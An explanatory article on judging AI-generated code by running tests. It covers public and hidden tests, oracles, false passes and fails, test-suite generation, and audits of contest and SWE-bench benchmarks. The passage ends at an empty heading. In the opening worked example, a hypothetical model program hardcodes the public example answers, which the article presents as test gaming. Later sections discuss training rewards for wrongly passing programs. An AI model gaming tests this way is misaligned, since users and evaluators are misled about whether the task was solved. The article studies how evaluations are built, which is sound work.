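# Judging AI-written code by running tests: public examples, hidden tests and execution traces

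## What it means to judge code by running tests

Large language models can write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and evaluators usually find out whether such a program is correct by running it. They give the program a set of inputs, check what it does with each, and record a pass or a fail. AI companies advertise new models with these results, and Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that other companies consult the same scores when deciding which coding tools to buy. Developers also use test results while training a model and while a model is working on a program.

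The specification is what the program is supposed to do, as stated in the task given to the model. A test case is an input and a way to decide whether the program behaves correctly on it. Several test cases make a suite. The verdict is the pass or fail result of running a program on one test or a whole suite.

### A small worked problem

Take this specification: given a list of numbers, return the second-largest distinct value, or None if there is none. (None is what the programming language Python uses for "no value".) The task statement prints two test cases, the public examples: [3, 1, 2] gives 2, and [5, 9] gives 5. Suppose a model answers with this program:

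```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

The program sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second item from the end. It passes both public examples. But the grader also has hidden tests, which the model cannot read. One is [4, 4, 1], where the right answer is 1 but the program returns 4. Another is [7], where the right answer is None, but the list has no second item from the end, so Python stops with an error.

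Both verdicts are "fail", but anyone can see a crash, while recognizing that 4 is wrong requires knowing that the right answer is 1. The source of the right answer for a test input is called the oracle. Here a person can work out the answer in their head, but for a suite of hundreds of inputs, the oracle is more often a reference solution, which is a program accepted as correct for the benchmark.

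The verdict alone gives no hint of what went wrong. An execution trace, a record of the program's run, gives more:

```
xs              [4, 4, 1]
sorted(xs)      [1, 4, 4]
sorted(xs)[-2]  4
```

The second line shows the mistake, because the sorted list still contains both 4s. A programmer or model reading that line will probably try removing duplicates before sorting, using `sorted(set(xs))` in Python. The code will then need a check for lists with fewer than two distinct values.

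If the grader had used only the two public examples, the one-line program would have passed despite being wrong. This is a false pass, which many papers call a false positive. A false fail is a correct program that the tests reject. An incorrect oracle can cause both at once. Suppose whoever wrote the reference solution overlooked the word "distinct", so the stored answer for [4, 4, 1] is 4. Every correct program then fails that test, while the incorrect sorted(xs)[-2] passes it.

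Now compare a different program that also passes both public examples:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if xs == [5, 9]: return 5
```

This one stores the two example answers and computes nothing. The one-line program is an honest mistake and a fairly good attempt, since it is right on every list of two or more numbers whose largest value occurs only once. Both programs overfit to the tests, meaning they pass the tests the model could see and fail on other valid inputs. But only the program with the stored answers is a case of test gaming, which means passing tests by a method that does not solve the task. The verdicts do not reliably separate test gaming from honest mistakes. A Python function that ends without returning anything returns None, so the program with the stored answers happens to pass the hidden test [7]. It fails the other hidden test,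 and the one-line program fails both.

### Why resemblance to a reference solution is a poor measure

Running generated code takes more work than reading it, because the code can do damage and evaluators have to run it in an isolated environment. Comparing a program's text with that of a reference solution is easier, and for some years researchers mostly did that, often with BLEU, a score based on the short runs of words two texts share.

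How closely a program's text matches a reference solution is a poor guide to whether the program is correct. In the example, the wrong sorted(xs)[-2] is a few characters away from the core of a correct solution. A program that goes through the list once, keeping track of the largest and second-largest values so far, is also correct but shares almost no text with that solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running tests instead, partly because matching cannot account for the huge number of programs that behave the same as the reference. They also used BLEU to score programs written by OpenAI's Codex model against reference solutions, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, with wrong programs often scoring higher than right ones.

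More elaborate measures of resemblance have a similar problem. CodeBLEU also compares the grammatical structure of two programs and the way data flows through them. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) reports that of 100 programs ChatGPT wrote from text descriptions, using the prompt that had done best, only 31 behaved the same as the reference, partly because some descriptions were vague. Exact matching, by contrast, can reject correct code. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 bug fixes judged correct, of which 45 differed in their text from the developers' fix, so a grader requiring an exact match would have rejected about a quarter of them.

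Chen and colleagues thought perhaps the most convincing reason to judge code by running tests was that human programmers already do, since most organisations require new code to pass tests before merging it.

### Why passing does not prove a program right

The limits of testing were known long before language models. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) described a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

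The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains an exception: if a function has few enough possible inputs, a tester can run every one, and passing them all proves the function correct. Few programs of interest have so few inputs. In *Structured programming*, Dijkstra concluded that a proof of correctness should rest on the program's text, not on samples of its behaviour. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) agree that formal proof would be ideal, but they considered a general verifier for arbitrary programming problems too hard to build, so they set out to improve the tests.

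The choice of test inputs matters more than their number. sorted(xs)[-2] would pass a thousand more tests on lists of distinct numbers but fail on a single list with a repeated maximum. Liu and colleagues found a similar false pass in a program ChatGPT wrote to return the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. The program sorted the elements correctly but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. It passed every test in the benchmark but failed when they tried it on two copies of the list [6, 8, 1]. With about 80 times as many tests across the whole benchmark, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

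A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one because a single counterexample refutes a program. This holds only if the oracle is right and the specification asks for the behaviour under test, and neither is guaranteed. Liu and colleagues found that some of the benchmark's reference solutions were wrong. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) examined tasks that six models had all failed. They found that some prompts left a detail open, such as the column names of an output file, while the tests accepted only one choice.

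### Three settings

Most published results come from three kinds of task, which differ in who writes the tests and what the model is shown.

In the simplest tasks, the model writes a single function. In 2021 Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They wrote the problems by hand because the public code that models train on already contains solutions to most existing exercises. They also wrote the tests, an average of 7.7 per problem. The prompt contains the function's name, its arguments and a short description of its purpose, often with an example or two, and the model writes the body. The tests are not in the prompt, though anyone can download them. When the benchmark came out, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. By 2025 the best model that Sharifloo and colleagues tried failed only two, so HumanEval no longer distinguishes between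 strong models.

Programming contests supply harder problems, and they used hidden tests long before AI entered them. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, each with its release date, so evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The model sees the full problem statement with its public examples, and about 17 hidden tests per problem decide the grade. For AtCoder, these are the contest's own tests. LeetCode does not release its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate inputs, and added some tests that the site had revealed when it rejected a submission. They left out problems that allow several correct answers, because comparing a solution's output with one stored output would fail valid solutions.

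Repository tasks come closest to the daily work of a programmer. A repository contains all the files in a software project, and an issue is a bug report or feature request. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the files. The patch is judged by tests that the project's developers added when they fixed the issue, and the model is not shown these tests. At least one test must fail before the fix and pass after it, and a median of 51 more check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work.

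False fails are a particular danger here because the developers wrote those tests with their own fix in mind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found the same problem in SWE-Milestone, another benchmark built on real projects. Parts of the code whose tests depend on an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without such a dependency. OpenAI at first recommended a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

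### Uses beyond grading

When tests only grade a finished program, an error in them makes the score somewhat too high or too low. Test results are also used for repair, selection and training, and each of these involves an optimiser, meaning a process that pushes towards passing the tests. An optimiser tends to find whatever the tests let through, including programs that pass only because of errors in the tests. Wu and colleagues mention an experiment in which novice programmers, using a test suite to fix small programs, also produced fixes that overfitted to it.

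In repair, the model gets the result of a failed test and tries again. LiveCodeBench includes this task, giving the model its own wrong program with the error message or the failing test case. A wrong test can then lead the model to break a correct program, as could happen if the stored answer for [4, 4, 1] is 4. Weak tests also cause problems. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which models fixed repository issues with the help of machine-generated tests, while the benchmark's own tests stayed hidden. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that initially passed the generated tests, 50 failed the hidden ones. After rounds of revision, 64 of 251 did. Revision therefore added a net 22 passes, 14 of them false. For GPT-4o, the figures went from 58 of 176 to 71 of 198, a net gain of 22 passes, 13 of them false. Revision produced more correct patches for both models, but passing the generated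 tests became weaker evidence that a patch was correct.

Selection means sampling many programs and keeping one that passes, and it can greatly improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex on a set of contest-style tasks and discarded those that failed the three public examples. On the introductory problems, a program from the remainder was right 22.8% of the time, against 4.1% for a program taken without filtering. (Papers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests.) But filtering also concentrates false passes. Suppose that of 100 attempts at the second-largest problem, two are correct, ten are sorted(xs)[-2], and the rest fail the public examples. An attempt picked at random is a false pass one time in ten, but an attempt picked from the twelve that survive the filter is a false pass five times in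 six. Improving that ratio requires a better test, because drawing more samples does not change it.

Test verdicts have the greatest effect in training, where they change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training procedure makes whatever earned a reward more likely in future. For code, the reward is usually for passing the tests. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,632 repository tasks in seven programming languages, also released 4,723 instances to start a collection for this kind of training. A false pass in such a collection rewards the model for a wrong program, and a false fail teaches it to avoid a right one. Researchers can correct a benchmark score later, but a habit learned from faulty tests may carry over to tasks whose tests are sound. Chen and colleagues were already worried about false fails in 2021, when they collected practice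 problems for Codex. They had the model attempt each problem 100 times and discarded any problem on which no attempt passed, since its description might be ambiguous or the problem too hard. This filter removes tests that reject everything, but not test suites that accept wrong programs such as `sorted(xs)[-2]`.

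## Writing a test suite that rejects wrong programs

A test suite catches `sorted(xs)[-2]` only if it includes a list with a repeated maximum or a list with fewer than two items. Contest sites have experts who think of such cases, but most sites keep their tests private, so researchers who want to grade or train models usually have to build their own. The steps are fairly settled for single functions and contest problems. Researchers generate inputs, remove the invalid ones, get the right answers from trusted solutions, and decide how to compare outputs and how long a program may run. A missing input can let wrong programs pass, while a mistake in a later step mostly causes correct programs to fail.

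### Producing inputs

Writing test inputs by hand is slow, and the resulting suites are small. Mutation enlarges them by making small changes to existing inputs. EvalPlus, the tool that Liu and colleagues built to enlarge HumanEval, first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and a few existing tests to generate difficult inputs. It then mutates those inputs according to their type, moving a number up or down by one, or removing, repeating or replacing an item in a list. For example, if the task is to find the second-largest distinct value, repeating the 3 in [3, 1, 2] exposes the bug in `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which then returns 3 instead of 2.

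But mutated inputs stay close to the originals, and small inputs will not expose a slow program. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi et al., 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node up to the root, one step at a time. On a random tree with 100,000 nodes this takes roughly a million steps, because random trees are shallow, but on a single chain of the same size it takes about five billion. A suite therefore needs an input that is large and unusually shaped.

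A language model cannot reliably type out a tree of that size, but it can write a short program that prints one. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write such generator programs, and combined several kinds of input for each problem:

- ten small inputs that the model wrote directly, imitating the public examples;
- twenty random inputs from a generator that respects the types and ranges in the statement;
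- for problems with answers such as Yes or No, a separate generator for each answer in place of the single random one, because random inputs might nearly all give the same answer;
- inputs from "hacking" generators, for which the model first described some flawed solutions and then the situations in which they would fail or run too long.

The last kind is named after hacks on Codeforces, which are inputs that users submit to break someone else's accepted program. *Codehacks* (2025) collects these inputs into a dataset. Hacks show how much a site's standard tests can miss. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses 1,046 programs from another site, the Universal Online Judge, that passed the standard tests but later failed on an input a user found.

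### Removing illegal inputs

A problem statement sets constraints on its inputs, for example that a graph has no cycles. A correct program may rely on them, so failing on a graph with a cycle doesn't show that it is wrong. A validator is a program that checks whether an input meets every constraint in the statement. Liu and colleagues wrote these checks into the functions themselves, as lines such as `assert n > 0`. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write a validator for each problem. They also included the validator in the prompt when they asked for input generators, which made the generated inputs more likely to be valid.

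Validators can be wrong too. One that is too strict only throws away usable tests, but one that is too lax causes correct programs to fail. *AutoCode* (2025), a system that writes whole contest problems, generates several candidate validators and tests them to pick the most reliable one. Without that step, its suites rejected 1.3% of correct programs.

### Getting the right answers and comparing them

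A single reference solution may contain a bug, so builders often run several trusted solutions and keep the answers on which they agree. He et al. ran up to eight human-written solutions per problem and accepted the answers if two of the programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. Running several solutions also helps expose illegal inputs, because a single program may print a plausible answer to an input that makes no sense. But Luo, Huang et al. (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, found that some accepted solutions time out on large, legal inputs, so a builder who requires every solution to finish will throw out some of the best tests. They therefore chose eight solutions from the fastest fifth.

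Comparing outputs character by character works when there is only one right answer. If a problem accepts any shortest path, for example, the suite needs a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Of the problems He and colleagues collected, 25.4% needed one. LiveCodeBench was meant to exclude such problems, but some got through. *GVS5H* (2026) found four in a set of 100 LiveCodeBench problems, and regrading those four by the contests' rules changed the score in 104 of 118 evaluation runs. The benchmark's own list of errors has eleven others.

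Decimal answers need a tolerance, because two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order and differ in the last digit.

Time limits matter more when judging programs written by models than by people. He et al. found that 30.0% of the wrong programs from three language models failed by running too long, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human ones. Tests that catch slow programs are also harder to generate. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1's tests exposed 42.0% of the Codeforces submissions that gave wrong answers but only 20.9% of those that were too slow. A time limit copied from a contest site may also be unfair on a different machine. *Beyond the Verdict* reran every program in its own dataset on its judge and kept only those that received the same score as before.

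### Measuring a suite

To find out how good a suite is, researchers run it on programs they already know to be correct or wrong, usually because the contest site has judged them. He and colleagues report two numbers:

precision = correct programs that pass ÷ all programs that pass

recall = correct programs that pass ÷ all correct programs

False passes lower precision and false fails lower recall. Precision also depends on what share of the programs are correct, and so on who wrote them. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, 25 wrong ones also pass, and precision is 95%. If only 20 are correct, 49 wrong ones pass, and the same suite has a precision of 29%. The same happens with real programs. On the hardest problems, He and colleagues' tests had a precision of 82.4% for programs by GPT-4o and 55.9% for programs by the much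 weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Precision figures can therefore be compared only when they come from the same set of programs.

Other researchers report the share of wrong programs that the suite rejects. This share depends on how subtle their bugs are, but not on how many correct programs are tested alongside them.

### Early findings: HumanEval, APPS and CodeContests

Liu and colleagues increased the number of tests per problem in HumanEval from an average of 9.6 to 764.1. Pass rates fell by different amounts across the 26 models they tested. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but overtook it on the enlarged set, so the weaker tests had also led to an incorrect ranking of the models.

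Most of the new tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues picked out a much smaller suite that ran the same branches of the reference solution, caught the same bugs planted in it, and rejected the same wrong programs from other models. This suite averaged 16.1 tests per problem and was nearly as effective as the full set.

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, estimated that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all tests in existing contest datasets were wrong. APPS, a widely used collection of programming problems, was at the top of that range. For their own dataset, CodeContests, they added tests by mutating existing inputs and using the outputs of accepted solutions as the expected answers. This reduced the share of wrong programs among those that passed to 4%.

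But these were only the programs that gave wrong answers. Of the programs that passed in CodeContests, 46% (according to He and colleagues) would still have failed the real contest, almost all because they were too slow. The mutated inputs were mostly small, so even slow programs could finish within the time limit.

### HardTests and its training experiment

He and colleagues built HardTests by applying their method to 26,600 problems from 13 contest sites, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem. They compared it with CodeContests and with TACO, whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. The table gives precision and recall in percent, averaged over difficulty levels.

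| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| Human contestants | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

HardTests has the best recall throughout and the best precision on model-written programs. TACO has slightly higher precision on human-written programs, but it rejects almost a fifth of the correct ones. Much of HardTests' gain comes from its generator programs. On the hardest problems, precision for programs written by the 7B model was 8.0% using only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 47.7% after adding the random generators, and 55.9% after adding the hacking generators.

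To see whether better tests produce a better model, the HardTests paper trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with rewards based on TACO's tests and once with rewards based on HardTests. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, with one attempt at each, the untrained model solved 38.5%, the TACO version 37.0% and the HardTests version 39.4%. With ten attempts, the figures were 56.2%, 57.1% and 64.8%.

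The ten-attempt result is fairly good evidence that the tests mattered, but the one-attempt difference between the trained versions amounts to fewer than three problems. The results were less clear in a second experiment, where He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 5,000 of its own solutions, choosing ones that passed HardTests, ones that failed, or a random mixture. All three lowered the one-attempt score, to 36.0% for the passing solutions, 34.0% for the failing ones and 32.8% for the mixture. If only the tests' verdicts mattered, the mixture should have scored between the other two.

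### Why more random tests stop helping

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 100 random tests per AtCoder problem caught about 83% of wrong submissions, and that by then, adding more random tests caught few more. They attribute this to random tests being similar, so if one misses a bug, the next probably will too.

They borrow a formula from survey sampling. If the correlation between tests is ρ, then *n* tests are worth only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number approaches 1/ρ however large *n* becomes. If a single test catches a bug with probability *p*, the chance of catching it approaches

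1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ)

With *p* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, any number of tests is equivalent to at most five independent ones, which puts the ceiling at about 83%. The formula is an approximation that treats ρ as constant, but it fits the shape of their curves.

SAGA gives a language model human solutions to each problem. Ten correct solutions show which special cases good programmers guard against. The model also gets pairs in which the same person submitted a wrong program and later a correct one, so it can look for inputs on which the two programs give different outputs. On 270 recent problems, with 50 tests each, SAGA's suites rejected 90.6% of wrong submissions, compared with 81.1% for random inputs and 71.1% for EvalPlus.

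Ma and colleagues also use a much stricter measure, the share of problems for which the suite rejects every known wrong submission (about 41 per problem). SAGA did this on 32.6% of problems and random inputs on 16.7%. If SAGA's misses had been scattered at random, it would have rejected every wrong submission on only about 2% of problems. The misses must therefore cluster on particular problems, where a training reward would be repeatedly wrong.

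### Counting independent errors

The share of wrong programs rejected can flatter a suite, because most wrong submissions make the same few obvious mistakes. Luo and colleagues deal with this by arranging the results in a matrix, with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and writing 1 where the program fails. Here are three wrong programs for the second-largest problem:

| Program | [4, 4, 1] | [2, 8, 8] | [7] |
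|---|---|---|---|
| A: `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: like A, but returns None for lists shorter than two | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B mishandles short lists and C mishandles repeated values. A has both errors, and its row is the sum of the other two. The second column repeats the first. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, each row that is a combination of the others, and here it is 2. Luo and colleagues interpret the rank as the number of independent error patterns. A matrix has the same rank by columns as by rows, so the rank is also an upper bound on the number of tests needed to tell those patterns apart. Here, [4, 4, 1] and [7] are enough.

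Any two of the three programs would form a basis, meaning a smallest set of rows from which the others can be derived. Luo and colleagues want the basis whose programs overlap least. The overlap between two programs is the number of tests both fail divided by the number that at least one fails. It is 0 for B and C, 1/3 for A and B, and 2/3 for A and C, so they would keep B and C. With thousands of submissions, finding the best basis takes too much computation. Their algorithm, WrongSelect, starts from a random basis, swaps programs in and out as long as that reduces the overlap, and repeats this from many starting points.

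The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, under 2% of the submissions Luo and colleagues began with. They tested 13 language models with five methods of generating tests. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the HardTests method, rejected 62.96% of the wrong programs. No method that worked without a trusted solution rejected more than 36.03%. They also ran one method on 100 problems with all the wrong submissions included, and it rejected nearly 100% of them, compared with little more than half of the TC-Bench selection.

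The rank is only a rough guide. Two different bugs that make programs fail the same official tests count as one pattern, though a new test may separate them. A wrong program that passes every official test never enters the matrix, because nobody knows it is wrong.

### Auditing AtCoder's own tests

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (August 2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues looked for such programs among 20,375 C++ submissions that AtCoder had accepted. The submissions covered 106 problems of medium difficulty, with up to 200 submissions per problem. Five coding agents wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem: Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent saw the problem statement and one accepted human solution, but not the official tests, any verdicts, or the submissions under audit, so it could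 not aim a test at a particular program.

When an accepted submission failed one of these tests, Xie and colleagues checked the failure in three ways before counting it. First, a majority of eight accepted solutions, including the one the agent had seen, had to agree on the right answer. Brute-force programs, which are slow but simple enough to trust, settled disputes. Second, the input had to satisfy a validator that a language model had written from the problem statement alone. Before use, each validator had to accept every official input and reject an empty one. Third, the failure had to recur when they ran the program again.

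For Codex, the count went as follows:

| Step | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Codex's tests | 746 |
| The official tests do catch these, as too slow | −10 |
| The failure did not recur reliably | −7 |
| A larger vote supported the flagged program | −125 |
| The outputs differed only by rounding | −15 |
| Confirmed as wrong | 589 |

Xie and colleagues checked each flag against a larger sample of 80 accepted submissions. For the 125 flags, most of the sample agreed with the flagged program and not with the eight trusted solutions. All but two of the 125 came from a single problem. Elsewhere, eight solutions were more than enough. One trusted solution would have confirmed 92.5% of the 589, and three would have confirmed all of them. The number of solutions seems to matter less than whether they share a mistake.

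Of the 589 wrong programs that Codex found, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. They were spread over 74 of the 106 problems. The other agents' confirmed totals ranged from 514 to 597, and all five agents together found 906 different wrong programs, or 4.4% of the sample. Xie and colleagues excluded from that figure 24 submissions over rounding and 1,094 because every input that made them fail was illegal. None of Codex's 589 were among those excluded. Without validators, the audit would have reported about 2,000 buggy programs, more than half of them based only on illegal inputs.

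The count of 906 looks reliable. Independently written solvers confirmed 905 of the cases, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 203 by hand and overturned none. The count is probably too low for the submissions sampled, because the researchers did not look for legal replacements for the illegal inputs and did not count slow programs as buggy. It does not give an error rate for AtCoder as a whole, because the sample took only the earliest submissions for each problem, about 9% of the accepted C++ ones, and excluded problems with several right answers.

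The audit does not show that the agents' tests are better than AtCoder's. On submissions that AtCoder had rejected, again excluding slow programs, the official tests caught 93.6%, the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and the same number of random inputs caught 82.7%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 programs that the official ones caught, so a careful grader would use the official tests as well as the agents'.

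Agents look like the best choice for writing tests when no official tests are available. Xie and colleagues collected 63 wrong programs for 41 new Codeforces problems, all of which passed the public examples. With 50 inputs per problem, Claude Code's tests caught 95.2% of them. An improved version of the CodeContests method caught 80.9%, the original mutation method 50.5% and random inputs 45.3%. These figures can be used to rank the methods, but they are all too high because the set contains only programs that at least one method caught. In a comparison on 62 wrong programs, DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 90.3% when it worked as an agent and 66.5% when it had to write the tests in a single reply.

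### How often LiveCodeBench passes a wrong program

Many of LiveCodeBench's problems come from LeetCode, so researchers can check its tests against LeetCode's official judge. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) planted small bugs in correct programs, asked models to repair them, and submitted to LeetCode 216 repaired programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests. LeetCode rejected four, a false-pass rate of 1.85%. For programs that models write from scratch, the paper cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101, which it credits to Ma and colleagues. Ma and colleagues themselves report much higher rates on harder problems. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests, and in 40% for hard problems.

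*Precise Debugging Benchmark* suggests that the gap between 1.85% and 6.5% arises because a model repairing a program starts with code that is almost right. If it changes only a few lines, the tests need only catch mistakes in those lines, whereas a program written from scratch can go wrong anywhere. The four rejected repairs fit this explanation, since on average only about 25% of their edits were needed, compared with 45% in the accepted ones. Four programs is a small number, and with a sample of 216 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.7%. Still, the explanation is sensible, and it means that a false-pass rate measured on repairs should not be used for programs that a model writes from scratch.

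## Grading with tests taken from real software projects

A repository benchmark can use tests that a project's developers have already written, so its builders don't have to invent inputs or work out the right answers. Developers who fix a bug often add a test in the same change to catch the bug if it returns. These tests are easy to collect and come from people who know the code well. Their drawback, as mentioned earlier, is that the developers wrote them with their own fix in mind.

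### From a merged change to a task

The projects are on GitHub, a website that hosts code. A developer there proposes a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the builders of SWE-bench looked for merged pull requests that were linked to an issue and also changed the project's tests. Each one becomes a task in these steps:

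1. Restore the repository to its state just before the merge. The model gets this copy and the text of the issue.
2. Add the pull request's tests to the old code and run them. Then apply the developers' fix and run them again.
3. Keep the tests that fail the first time and pass the second time. These fail-to-pass tests check whether a patch resolves the issue.
4. Keep the tests that pass both times. These pass-to-pass tests check that a patch has not broken something else.
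5. To grade a model, apply its patch to the old code and run both sets. The patch has to pass every test.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used part of SWE-bench. The issue concerns a date-selection widget that crashed when someone submitted a very large year, month or day. The developers' test submits such a number and checks that the widget returns exactly the string "0-0-0". The test fails on the old code because the widget crashes, and it passes with the developers' fix, so it is a fail-to-pass test.

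However, "0-0-0" appears nowhere in the issue. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that the widget already handled other invalid dates by returning the values as submitted. A fix that did the same here would stop the crash but fail the test.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. The runs in step 2 check this for only two programs, the developers' fix and the unfixed code. Wu and colleagues explain that a test can pass the fix and fail the unfixed code, yet cover only one example of the required behaviour or depend on a name or message found only in the developers' fix.

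In ordinary development this does little harm. The person who writes the test has often written the fix too, and a colleague who later prefers a different error message can change the test to match. Developers also settle many details in long discussions with the maintainers, while the model gets only the issue. Brand and Denain took the maintainers' approval as a reason to trust the tasks, but the maintainers were deciding whether to accept a fix and had no reason to ask whether a stranger could pass its tests after reading only the issue.

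Hidden tests can be fair if they check only stated requirements. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a specification asks for support for the JSON and CSV file formats, a grader may fairly use a JSON file that the model has never seen. A grader that also tries a file in a third format, YAML, is enforcing an unstated requirement.

### Four faults

In its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI sorted most of the faulty tasks into four categories.

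**Some tests are stricter than the task.** They accept only the developers' way of solving the stated problem, so they reject code that solves it differently. Examples are the "0-0-0" test and the test described earlier that imports a function called get_annotation.

Some tests check for behaviour that the task description never mentions. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, is based on an issue with a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). The function misses the root x = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other bugs in the same function that the issue doesn't mention, and its tests cover all three. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

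These two categories overlap. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from the project vuls, the program has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions were to use the name of an application's directory if the application's own name cannot be read. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test accepts only "Sample", because the developers' fix removes the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues count this as an unstated requirement, but one could equally call the test too strict.

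**Some tests check too little.** A task from the project flipt asks for a cache, which stores results so that the program can reuse them. The graded tests cover only error cases, so a patch passes even if its function for storing results does nothing and its function for fetching them always returns false. Pass-to-pass tests can also miss problems. Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the pull request touched, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass.

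**Misleading prompts.** The instructions contradict the tests. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the model has to turn entries in a table of contents into formatted text. The prompt specifies the format down to single spaces and gives examples, but the hidden test demands something else. With a dot standing for each leading space, the two versions are:

```
example in the prompt      ·| Chapter 1 | 1
hidden test               ··| Chapter 1 | 1
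```

A model fails if it follows the example exactly. To pass, it would have to disregard the instructions in the specific way the tests require, so a pass would be more suspicious than a failure.

Weak tests cause false passes, and the other three faults cause false fails. An auditor who starts from the tasks that models fail will therefore find mostly false fails. It is also harder to decide what counts as a weak test, because the developers' fix may include required behavior that a reader could not infer from the prompt. *TestJack* (2026) treats this case separately.

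### Screening SWE-bench

OpenAI made the first large attempt to remove such tasks in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people looking at each one. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that the reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and released them that August as SWE-bench Verified.

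The new set soon became the usual way to compare coding agents. Its leaderboard had 133 entries by September 2025, more than half of them from companies (Martinez and Franch, 2026, *What's in a Benchmark?*).

Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the 500 tasks were still faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, that would be about 6% of the benchmark. The 10% figure comes from applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved.

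OpenAI's February 2026 audit found considerably more. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had tests that were too strict, 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

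The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them, and faulty tests make such failures more likely. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The share for the whole benchmark is probably higher, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in this audit. Tasks with weak tests are especially likely to be among those 362, since weak tests make a task easier to pass.

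### Memorised fixes

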